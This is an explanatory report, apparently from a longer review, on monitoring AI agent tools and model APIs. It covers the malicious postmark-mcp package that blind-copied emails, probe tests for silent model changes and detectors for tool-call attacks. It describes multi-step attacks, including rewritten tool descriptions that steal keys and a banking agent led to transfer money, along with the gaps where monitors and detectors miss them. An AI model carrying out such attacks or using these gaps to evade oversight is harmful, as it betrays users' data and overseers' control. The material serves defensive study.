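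According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives the same dates, though it may have taken them from the press. If the dates are right, all fifteen harmless versions appeared within about two days. The case would then not be the betrayal of long-standing trust that accounts often present, or an example of Koi's warning that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before turning malicious.

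The scale of the theft is also uncertain, because nobody has published a count of stolen messages. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through the package. It got the 300 by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and it called the result a guess. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total.

Several checks could have prevented or revealed the theft, but at different times:

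| Check | Earliest useful date | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask whether Postmark publishes the package | 15 September | Postmark had no such package on npm |
| Read or test versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 | None | These versions did no harm |
| Pin one of those versions | Before 17 September | Version 1.0.16 never arrives |
| Compare the code of 1.0.16 with the previous version | 17 September | One new line with an outside address |
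| Compare each email's recipients with those the agent requested | First email after the update | An unrequested blind-copy recipient |
| Consult a list of known malicious packages | 26 September | A warning about version 1.0.16 |

Checking who published the package would have been the best defence, because it could have worked before the malicious line existed. Pinning the version would have protected only people who had installed an earlier one. A user who first installed the package after 17 September and pinned the latest version would have kept the malicious one.

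A hash of the whole package would have changed on 17 September, but a hash of the tool's definition probably would not have, since Koi reports that nothing changed except the added line. A customer therefore had to look at the code or the outgoing mail. Koi says that its system flagged the package as soon as the line appeared, but gives no date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's public report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release.

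OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published the entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) early the next day. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that MCP servers have no vulnerability database of their own. Existing databases such as OSV partly fill this gap. They can cover servers distributed as ordinary packages, but not remote servers, which have no package to list.

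Waiting before installing new releases can be a simple precaution. A customer who waited two weeks after each release would have avoided the malicious version, because the warnings appeared within that time. This works only if somebody else examines new releases in the meantime, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

Monitoring who received the emails would have worked because the tool ran on the user's machine and sent mail through the user's own Postmark account. Koi and Postmark advised users to search their email logs for the copies. If the tool had run on a remote server, the copies might not have appeared in those logs.

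### Which changes should require a new approval

Asking the user to approve every change is the simplest rule, but it would not protect them from a harmful one. Most changes are harmless, so people will learn to approve requests without reading them. When a harmful change came up among hundreds of harmless ones, they would approve it unread too.

Ameur and colleagues measured how many requests different rules would have produced for the packages in their sample. Under their own rule, an approval carries over only if the old schema also accepted every combination of values that the new one accepts for the arguments that carry authority. In symbols, the condition is V′ ⊆ V, where V is the set of combinations the old schema accepts and V′ is the set the new one accepts. By default, the rule treats every argument as if it carried authority, so it does not depend on anyone labelling the arguments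 correctly.

| Ask for a new approval when | Requests | Compatible widenings let through (of 412) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The schema might accept new values | 645 | 0 |

The counts cover tools present in both releases compared. Every rule would also trigger requests about the 907 tools that updates added. The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the researchers used that row's criterion to identify the 412 widenings. The request counts are more informative. Asking about wider inputs takes only 28 more requests than asking about broken calls, and about a third as many as asking about everything.

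The objection therefore has some force against the broadest rule, since 807 of its 2,004 requests concerned only a tool's description or title. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that even 645 requests over 21 months could encourage people to approve without reading. They did not test the rules on users, so it is unknown how many requests people would read or how many they would consider unnecessary.

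Grouping requests by update could reduce the number of interruptions. One server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a client could present all of those changes as a single question. The 84 changes that the automatic labeller flagged came from only 20 updates. Grouping would also make it more realistic for someone to read the requests, and it might reduce the cost of handling alerts.

Asking less often can also let risky changes through. The narrower rule ignores reworded descriptions, although these can influence which tool a model chooses. It would probably also have missed postmark-mcp's malicious update, because the theft required no new input. Schema rules can limit what an agent may ask a tool to do, but they can't show what the tool does with the request.

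At present, most clients request too few new approvals. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients, software libraries and scanners in September 2026. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine requested a new approval when a tool's inputs widened. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the inputs change. One library could flag changed definitions, but only if a developer turned the feature on.

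The risk of careless approval justifies interrupting people less often, but not letting every update through. Pinning a tool to its approved version holds back updates without interrupting anyone, and software can compare the old and new code before a person has to decide. The user of the unit converter can keep the approved version and ignore most updates. A new outside address in the code of a locally installed email tool deserves a person's attention even if the description and schema are unchanged. The clinic may have none of these options for its rented ranking model, in which case it has to look for changes in the model's answers.

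## Testing a live tool with repeated probe queries

A clinic can use probe queries to monitor a rented model even if it cannot pin the version. It records the model's answers to a set of test questions at approval, then repeats the questions on a schedule and checks whether the answers have changed. This is active monitoring, because the clinic sends its own queries instead of waiting for real use to reveal a problem. The method works on any tool that returns an answer, including one on a remote server.

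### Why exact comparison fails

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever an answer differs from the stored one. This works for the unit converter, since five miles should always give the same number of kilometres. A language model would set off constant alarms, because it often answers the same question differently.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token.

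Answers vary even at temperature zero. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the server rounds its calculations. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The lab got 1,000 identical answers by making the calculations independent of batch size. But this slows the server down, which gives providers a reason not to do it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the version it describes.

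Routine maintenance can also change a tool's answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it did not show that the answers had become worse.

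### A two-sample test

A better method is to test whether the old and new answers could have come from the same probability distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, write it as π_tgt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) for every input x, where π_tgt(y | x) is the probability that the model under test gives answer y to input x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. In monitoring, the reference model is the tool as it was at approval. A customer can try only some inputs, so a test can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but cannot establish that it holds for every input.

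Suppose that on the day of approval, the clinic asks its ranking model 20 times which of two messages, A and B, is more urgent, and the model picks A 18 times. A month later, the clinic repeats the 20 queries and the model picks A 11 times. A simple two-sample statistic is the difference between the two shares, 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

A permutation test shows whether 0.35 is surprisingly large. The clinic pools the 40 answers, 29 of which are A, and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 20. If the model has not changed, the actual split into old and new answers is equivalent to a random one. About 3.1% of random splits give a difference of at least 0.35, so the p-value is 0.031.

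The alarm threshold is the p-value below which the clinic investigates. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, this result would raise an alarm, but a clinic that ran the test daily could expect up to 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce that to about one every three years, but the model would then have to pick A 7 times or fewer, down from 18, to trigger the alarm. More message pairs or more repeats would let the clinic detect smaller changes at the same threshold.

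A monitor can also accumulate evidence over several tests. Leshin and colleagues' monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the answers with a baseline, and reports a change once the combined evidence is strong enough. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the first test after the change, but it took 18 tests to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. When the researchers monitored one model at several hosting companies, nearly every test of the DeepInfra version raised an alarm. Such alarms are of little use to a customer because they show only that the service is always somewhat unstable.

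### Log-probability tracking

A single answer shows only which token the model sampled. Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Testers can use these to detect small shifts in probability that might otherwise take hundreds of answers to notice.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and request one token in return, along with the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates. They repeat this to collect an older and a newer sample. Their statistic is the average change across the candidate tokens:

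S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two samples. A permutation test then gives a p-value, as in the clinic's example. One unrelated letter is usually enough because retraining or compressing a model tends to alter most of its internal numbers, which slightly shifts its response to almost any input.

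The researchers built the TinyChange benchmark to measure how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. Some copies had 1 to 512 steps of extra training, while others had some of their internal numbers removed or had noise added. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered copy as more different from the original than a fresh sample of the original. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

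Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, while asking 100 algebra questions and comparing the accuracy of the answers scored 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is the more accurate method. But at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, compared with $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then tested 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

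No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes. Two of the companies the researchers contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the changes looks superficial, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed.

The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also block the cheapest requests, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output per request to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter.

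### B3IT and border inputs

Several of the same researchers developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A border input is one for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token of the answer. At temperature zero, rounding decides which of these tokens appears, so repeated requests return a mixture of them. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time.

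Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, answers to border inputs, where the leading tokens are tied, become extremely sensitive to even very small changes in the model. If one token is clearly ahead, a small change has almost no effect. Most ordinary questions are therefore poor probes for small changes, because the model would give the same first token before and after.

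B3IT works in three steps:

1. Send many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of these border inputs 50 times and store the answers as the reference.
3. On each later test, send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

In the simplest form of the comparison, the null hypothesis is that the set of possible tokens has not changed. The alarm sounds if a token appears in one sample but not in the other. For an input with k equally likely tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

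k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

With two tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, this comes to about 0.25, because three draws from two equally likely tokens all match a quarter of the time. With ten new answers, it falls to about 0.002. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used only three new answers, but they measured how far the token frequencies had moved and averaged the result over the five inputs.

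The two papers compared their methods with others as follows. Costs are for hourly tests over a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The 2026 paper used a larger set of models, so only results from the same year are directly comparable.

| Paper | Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 2025 | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
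| 2025 | Model Equality Testing, which compares longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| 2026 | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

The claim that B3IT is thirty times cheaper than the next-best text-only method comes from the last two rows. That method cost $67 and was still slightly less accurate. When the researchers limited it to B3IT's budget of $2.20, its AUC was only 0.61. Log-probability tracking is much cheaper than either method where a provider supports it.

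The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them, including some where the model had to write out part of its reasoning first. They monitored only 53 endpoints from an earlier list, once a day for 23 days, and found lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI confirms one of these changes in its public changelog, which records that it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer one. A customer who read the changelog could have learned of that change without probes. Both lists left out expensive endpoints, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

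### Changes that affect only some requests

A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Few probes may reach the cheaper model, so it can change the average result less than an honest provider's choice of temperature, hidden instructions or penalties for repeated words. A sensitive test can wrongly flag any of these settings as a substitution.

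Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by widening the null hypothesis. Under their version, the answers come from the advertised model with some legitimate combination of settings. The customer needs a copy of the advertised model and then does the following:

1. Send ordinary prompts to the provider and use the local copy to measure how surprising each answer is. The score is in standard deviations from what the model would expect of its own writing.
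2. Find the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest setting causes across all the answers.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain. The researchers set this limit by simulating 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they classed as honest from public information and a short check. With 200 requests per test, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint, and far lower on most. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model, advertised model and request type.

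The method was weakest when the substitute closely resembled the advertised model. With long answers, it detected the previous release of a Qwen model, served by the model's developer, at most 7% of the time, even when that release handled a quarter of the requests. The false alarm rate depends on which settings the researchers list as legitimate. When they left out repetition penalties, the method wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's endpoint 27% of the time on short answers.

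A customer without a copy of the model can check for substitution by asking questions whose answers stay stable when harmless settings change. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones it consistently gets wrong, because another model is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. In trials with 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same or a lower price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 control runs. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at companies that resell access to models. The method needs a trusted source of the original model for comparison, so it is better for checking a reseller than the original provider.

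Partial changes can also be accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent 0.8% of requests for one of its models to the wrong servers. Fifteen independent probes would have had an 11% chance of including at least one affected request. The share later rose to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Sending probes in separate sessions therefore reduces the risk that they all reach a correct server and miss the fault.

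### ProbeID and agent tools

Agent tools often return structured data, which is easier to compare than the prose that models write. In ProbeID, Chen and colleagues record a tool's responses to as many as 512 valid inputs when the tool is approved. Before each comparison, software removes fields that are expected to change, such as timestamps and request numbers. It then measures the distance between the old and new responses, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If the distance is too large, the agent refuses to use the tool.

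In the census that found changed responses in 7 of 59 tools, Chen and colleagues repeated the original probes eleven times over 77 days. After one day, the responses of 12 tools had changed, but only four of those tools had changed by more than their normal variation. Three of the four reported weather or air quality, so their answers should change.

The fourth was a tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its responses and the approved ones rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues traced the change to the documentation service that the tool queries but did not identify the cause. The three tools that changed after a reinstall differed only in the wording of their error messages, and none of the seven changes is evidence of malice.

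An automatic rule would have missed four of the seven tools that had changed. Chen and colleagues applied one to the final responses, with up to 32 probes per tool, and it refused four tools. Three of these had changed, and the fourth was refused because of a timeout. Three of the missed tools had only one recorded probe each, which was too few to trigger the rule whatever the response.

A separate experiment tested whether probing protects an agent. The researchers gave an agent 16 tasks that used four tool servers, including a unit converter, and secretly replaced the servers with versions that returned some wrong values. They then repeated every call on the original server to identify the wrong values.

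| Protection | Corrupted calls | Tasks affected | Probe calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Up to 512 probes, graded distance | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Up to 32 probes, exact comparison | 22 of 1,138 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

Neither form of probing rejected any tool when the servers were genuine. Exact comparison needed far fewer probes than the graded distance because these tools normally give the same answer every time. The graded distance gives partial credit when only one field of a response is wrong, which makes the fault look smaller. The benchmark's task-success score was perfect with and without the corruption, so a customer who checked only whether tasks finished would not have noticed the wrong values.

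After the full set of probes, all the remaining corruption came from two tools whose faults the probes never triggered. One does calculations on stored tables of numbers, but the probes referred to tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other converts units in batches, and the software could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which involved an affected unit.

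If a tool has changed on a fraction φ of inputs, the probability that m random probes include at least one affected input is 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 32 probes give about an 81% chance. Repeating the same 32 inputs every day does not raise that chance, because inputs that missed the change yesterday will miss it today. Fresh inputs would help, but the customer needs trusted answers to compare the tool's answers with. ProbeID therefore records the tool's answers to a large set of inputs at approval and draws probes from that set at random. The random draw also makes it harder for a malicious tool to recognise the probes and behave well only for them.

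Because ProbeID compares only responses, it would miss an email tool that secretly copies messages but returns the normal confirmation. Testing the send function also means sending real messages, so the customer would need a test mailbox.

### What probes can tell the clinic

The ranking model is well suited to probes because it returns a simple choice that is easy to compare, and a test question has no side effects. The clinic can also use invented messages to avoid exposing patients' data.

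*Ventor-QTest* (2026) explains that an alarm from one of the sensitive tests can show that a service no longer behaves as claimed, but cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. The alarm also does not show whether the new rankings are worse, because the provider may have improved the model.

The most sensitive probes are the least informative about harm. A border input for this model is a pair of messages that it rates almost equally urgent. If its choice flips, two messages that belong close together may swap places, which will rarely matter to a patient. The clinic also needs pairs with a clear right answer, such as crushing chest pain and a prescription renewal. If the model ranked 198 of 200 such pairs correctly at approval and still ranks 197 correctly after the alarm, the change has probably done little damage to the clear cases. If it now ranks only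 185 correctly, staff should stop relying on its order until they understand why.

Chauvin and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for log-probability tracking, in which a cheap, frequent test prompts a fuller investigation when it detects a change. A clinic that used only the cheap test would not know how to respond to an alarm. If it used only the 200 clear pairs, it could miss a change that affected harder cases.

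Rare failures, such as underrating an emergency that a patient describes in an unusual way, are harder to find. If one message in 500 contains such a description, a random sample of 200 past messages has a 67% chance of containing none. The clinic can write unusual test messages, but they will cover only the failures that its staff think of.

Some faults also depend on how people use the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding agent perform worse but did not affect the underlying model service. One fault appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Probes sent directly to the model service would have missed all three. If the clinic's supplier wraps the model in its own software, the clinic should send its probes through that software, in the same way as real messages.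 Even then, probes that always start a new session would miss a fault that appears only after a session has been idle.

The rankings can also get worse even if the model has not changed. During an outbreak, patients may describe symptoms that were rare when the clinic chose its test messages. The model could rank these new messages badly and still answer every probe exactly as it did on the day of approval. To find that problem, the clinic has to examine how the model ranks the messages patients are actually sending.

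## What is needed to monitor a tool in real use

Probe queries test a tool on questions its customer has made up, so to learn how the tool handles real work, the customer has to monitor that work. Monitoring requires six parts, each of which relies on the ones before it. The table describes them for the email tool, using a hypothetical case in which its server has started blind-copying a stranger.

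| Part | For the email tool | If it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recording point | The mail provider's record of sent messages | Nobody can see the extra recipient |
| A log tied to tool version and user | Each message, with the employee's name, the agent's request and the tool's definition at the time | Staff cannot tell when the copying began or whose mail leaked |
| A description of normal behaviour | Mail goes only to the addresses the agent requested | The stranger looks like any other recipient |
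| A detector | A program that compares requested and actual recipients | The evidence stays in the log until somebody happens to look |
| A person who judges alerts | An employee who knows that the company copies some mail to its own archive | Nobody reads the alert, or a routine archive copy shuts down the office's mail |
| The power to stop the tool | Someone who can withdraw the tool's access to the mailbox | Staff watch the copying continue |

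In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide the upkeep of agents into similar stages: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. They point out that an agent can complete a task even when something has gone wrong. The blind copy is an example, since every email still reaches its intended recipient.

### Where to record behaviour

The simplest record is the agent's own transcript, which contains each request to the tool and each answer. A gateway, a program between a company's agents and their tools, records the same exchanges for all agents in one place. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend a gateway because it can also enforce rules, for example by refusing a call. All three work for vendors in this field, so they have a commercial interest in this advice. A gateway does not record the use of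 tools outside it, for example on staff members' own phones.

If a tool runs on the customer's machine, the customer can record the processes it starts and the network connections it makes. Some effects appear only later and in other places, such as the mail provider's list of recipients or a patient's diagnosis.

| Recording point | Unit converter | Email tool | Ranking model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
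| Inputs and outputs | Wrong conversions | The message requested and the result reported | Each pair of messages and the model's choice |
| Gateway | Which agents use it, and changes to its definition | A mass mailing spread over several agents | Little more than the inputs and outputs |
| Host's processes and network | Unexpected file access or connections | Only the connection to the remote server | Only the connection to the provider |
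| Later outcomes | Rarely anything | Who actually received each message | Emergencies among the low-ranked messages |

Even a unit converter can do harm that its answers do not show. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*ShieldNet*, 2026) inserted 29 kinds of attack into 139 real MCP servers without changing what the tools returned. One altered tool gave the correct time while copying the settings of devices on the network. Language models that read only the inputs and outputs missed almost all the altered tools, as expected, because the researchers had designed the attacks to leave both unchanged. A small model that the researchers trained on network traffic caught nearly all the altered tools.

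That detector had to read the contents of encrypted traffic. Without decryption, it wrongly flagged about 90% of the harmless cases, because an agent's ordinary encrypted calls look much like encrypted transfers of stolen data. The test covered only local servers and attacks that ran at every call, and it left out harm confined to the machine, such as deleted files. The method could not protect users of the remote email tool, because the server's onward connections never pass through the users' machines.

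Recording the host is not always better than recording the conversation. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* compared host records (system calls) with conversation records (tool definitions, prompts and transcripts) in 4,047 agent sessions. The researchers scored ten detectors by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives the average scores for three types of attack.

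| Attack | Conversation | System calls | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying secrets into a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planting a false reference in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The copied secrets never appear in the transcript, while a false reference changes only the text and leaves no unusual trace on the machine. The figures for manipulated preferences come from only 29 attack sessions. In a harder test, using attack families absent from the training data, seven of the ten detectors did best with both the transcript and the system calls, and the other three with system calls alone.

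Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, approach the choice of recording point by asking who could stop each attack. They assigned each of 49 attacks on MCP systems a primary layer, the earliest place where someone could prevent it, and a secondary layer as a fallback. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry and the secondary is the host application that runs the agent. The registry can examine only what the maker submits, but the harmful behaviour appears once the tool is running.

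Rostamzadeh and colleagues then judged which attacks each of 13 defences could address. Most of the defences scan tools or supervise their use, and few protect the connection between client and server. None addresses attacks that divert the agent's sequence of tool calls. They based these judgements on each product's design and did not measure what it detects. Their summary percentages also conflict with their detailed table. The summary gives ToolHive 100% coverage of registry attacks, but the table shows it covering none. The study is therefore more useful for deciding where to place a monitor than for choosing a product.

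### What the log has to contain

A log entry is of little use if staff cannot tell which session produced it. In the study that compared system calls with transcripts, every session ran in its own container with its own recorder. A check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, found none of the 8,240 recorded events in the wrong log. Many office workers use agents built into desktop applications or code editors, and the arrangement does not extend to these.

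The log also needs to record the tool's version. Shen and colleagues describe a server that passes an audit and starts stealing access keys weeks later, after an attacker rewrites one of its tool descriptions. If every log entry includes a hash of the tool's definition, staff can find the first call after the change and list the users affected. Staff may have to rely on the time of each call alone for changes that the hash cannot reveal, such as new code on a remote server.

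Recording which tools an agent called, without the text of the calls, is often not enough to detect attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The detectors reached an AUC of about 0.64 when given only tool names, response lengths and a short code for the arguments. When given the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of detector reached 0.89, and a simpler type reached 0.975.

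The higher scores may partly reflect how the sessions were collected. The harmless sessions came from eight AI models, whereas the attacks all targeted one, so a detector that reads the text could have learned to recognise that model's style. Text should still help, because an attacker can change a recipient's address without changing the tool's name or the number of calls. Keeping the text creates a privacy risk, particularly when the log contains patients' messages.

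Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Participants in NIST's workshops said they had difficulty logging across distributed systems, and one paper in the review notes that communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of every agent at the same instant. The email tool has this problem on a small scale, because the agent's transcript records the request, the gateway records the call, and the mail provider records the delivery. Unless the three records share an identifier, staff have to match them by time and may confuse two similar emails sent in the same minute.

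### What customers cannot see on a vendor's servers

The customer's record of a remote tool ends when the request is sent to the vendor. The clinic cannot see how long the model's provider keeps patients' messages, which employees can read them, whether the provider trains new models on them, or whether it passes them to another company. It may not know which model produced a given ranking. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about this, and one said of third-party applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data".

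Vendors cannot always share the information they hold. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and that promising privacy to one business customer can prevent a company from disclosing information to others. A clinic that wants information about its own account has a stronger case for getting it than one that wants to know how the model performs for everybody.

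A contract can supply some of the missing information:

| What the clinic cannot see | What the contract could require |
| --- | --- |
| How long the provider keeps messages | A fixed limit and written confirmation of deletion |
| Who else receives them | A list of subcontractors, with notice before it changes |
| Which employees have opened them | A regular export of the access records for the clinic's account |
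| Which model answered | A version identifier in every response and notice of changes |
| Whether data has leaked | A deadline for reporting incidents |

Most of these terms produce statements by the vendor that the clinic cannot check. These statements still help, because a specific false statement gives the clinic grounds to end the contract or claim damages. Version identifiers and access records are the most useful for monitoring because they arrive regularly and the clinic can compare them with its own log.

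An independent assessor could go further by inspecting the servers, tracing a sample of messages and checking whether deleted ones are gone. The contract would have to grant that access, and the clinic would have to ask what the assessor may publish. A workshop participant told NIST that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events". Like a check before use, a single inspection cannot show what happens afterwards, so only repeated inspections, or continuing access to the vendor's records, would amount to monitoring.

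Customers can also set a trap by putting an email address that they use nowhere else into a message in a test mailbox. Any mail sent to that address would be strong evidence that somebody had read the message or passed it on. A lack of mail would show very little, since someone who steals an address might never write to it.

### Types of detector

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a stated condition holds. Rules are quick and easy to explain, but somebody has to anticipate the harm, and the rules have to suit the tool. The server rules that flagged every agent session in the system-call study scored an AUC of only 0.57, barely better than guessing. A rule that compares requested and actual recipients tests exactly what the email tool is supposed to do.

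Other detectors learn what normal use looks like and flag departures from it. They can catch behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule about, but what counts as normal may depend on details unrelated to safety. When the same researchers tried their detectors on a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.66. They traced the fall mainly to a count of temporary files, which the first agent always created and the second often did not.

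Zavrak found that a detector using only tool names and other metadata scored 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.64 when the tasks were different. It had partly learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. Customers buying a trained detector should therefore ask how it performed on unfamiliar tasks. If a tool was harmful from the start, its baseline includes the harm, and the detector treats it as normal.

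A language model can also judge each call by reading it alongside the user's request. This helps when the same action, such as sending a contract to an outside address, is right in one case and wrong in another. But the model can give the request too much weight. In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 saw the altered clock's network traffic but passed it as harmless, reasoning that the user had asked for the time and received it. Newer and larger models raised many false alarms on the same kind of evidence, often because they mistook routine messages between machines for a search of the network.

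Customers can combine these methods. MCP-Guard, one of the products reviewed by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, first runs quick text-pattern checks, then a small trained classifier, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. This saves computing, but an attack that the early stages classify as clearly harmless never reaches the language model.

All these detectors can judge one call at a time, but some attacks are visible only across several calls, none of which is suspicious by itself. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that checks an agent's whole series of steps while the agent works. If a step looks wrong, the detector halts the agent before the next one, and the agent can return to the faulty step instead of starting again.

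### ChainWatch, a design for detecting sequences

Narayan and colleagues designed ChainWatch for attacks on MCP systems that spread over several calls. They cite an earlier study in which such chains succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1. ChainWatch would sit between the client and its servers, like a gateway, and process each call in three steps:

1. It turns the call into 20 numbers. These describe the type of action, how sensitive the arguments are, where data flows, the timing, and warning signs in the response, such as hidden instructions or a changed definition.
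2. A statistical model assigns the call to one of six stages of an attack: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) or exfiltration (sending data out).
3. Five rules examine the stages of the last ten calls. The window is ten calls long because the documented attacks took between four and seven.

The second step uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a series of unseen states from a series of observations. Here the states are the stages s₁, s₂, … and the observations are the calls v₁, v₂, …, each in the form of 20 numbers. The probability of a particular series of stages together with the calls is

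P(s, v) = π(s₁) B(v₁ | s₁) × ∏ A(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) B(vₜ | sₜ), where the product runs from t = 2 to the last call.

π gives the probability of starting in each stage, A the probability of moving from one stage to another, and B how well a call's features fit a stage. The context can therefore outweigh the call's own features. Suppose the last call was an injection, and the next one reads a file. Its features fit trust building slightly better than escalation, with values of 0.5 and 0.4. If A is 0.1 for a return to trust building and 0.5 for a move to escalation, the products are 0.05 and 0.20, so escalation is the better explanation.

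The five rules look for these patterns:

| Rule | Pattern | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data flows involving two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A late-stage read, then a network call that carries the data within five calls | Block |
| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A change to configuration at the escalation stage or later | Block |

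In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses a banking agent to steal money. The agent checks the balance (reconnaissance), lists the payees (trust building), adds the attacker as a payee (escalation) and transfers the money (exfiltration). According to Narayan and colleagues, R4 would give a warning at the third call and R3 would block the transfer.

The second part of that claim does not follow from the rules as written. R3 requires a read at a late stage, but the only reads in this attack are the first two calls, at the two earliest stages. The jumps between stages would produce warnings, but the money would still leave unless a person reacted in time. An example about stolen WhatsApp messages has a similar problem. The paper reports a critical alert, but the only rule it names is R4, which gives warnings.

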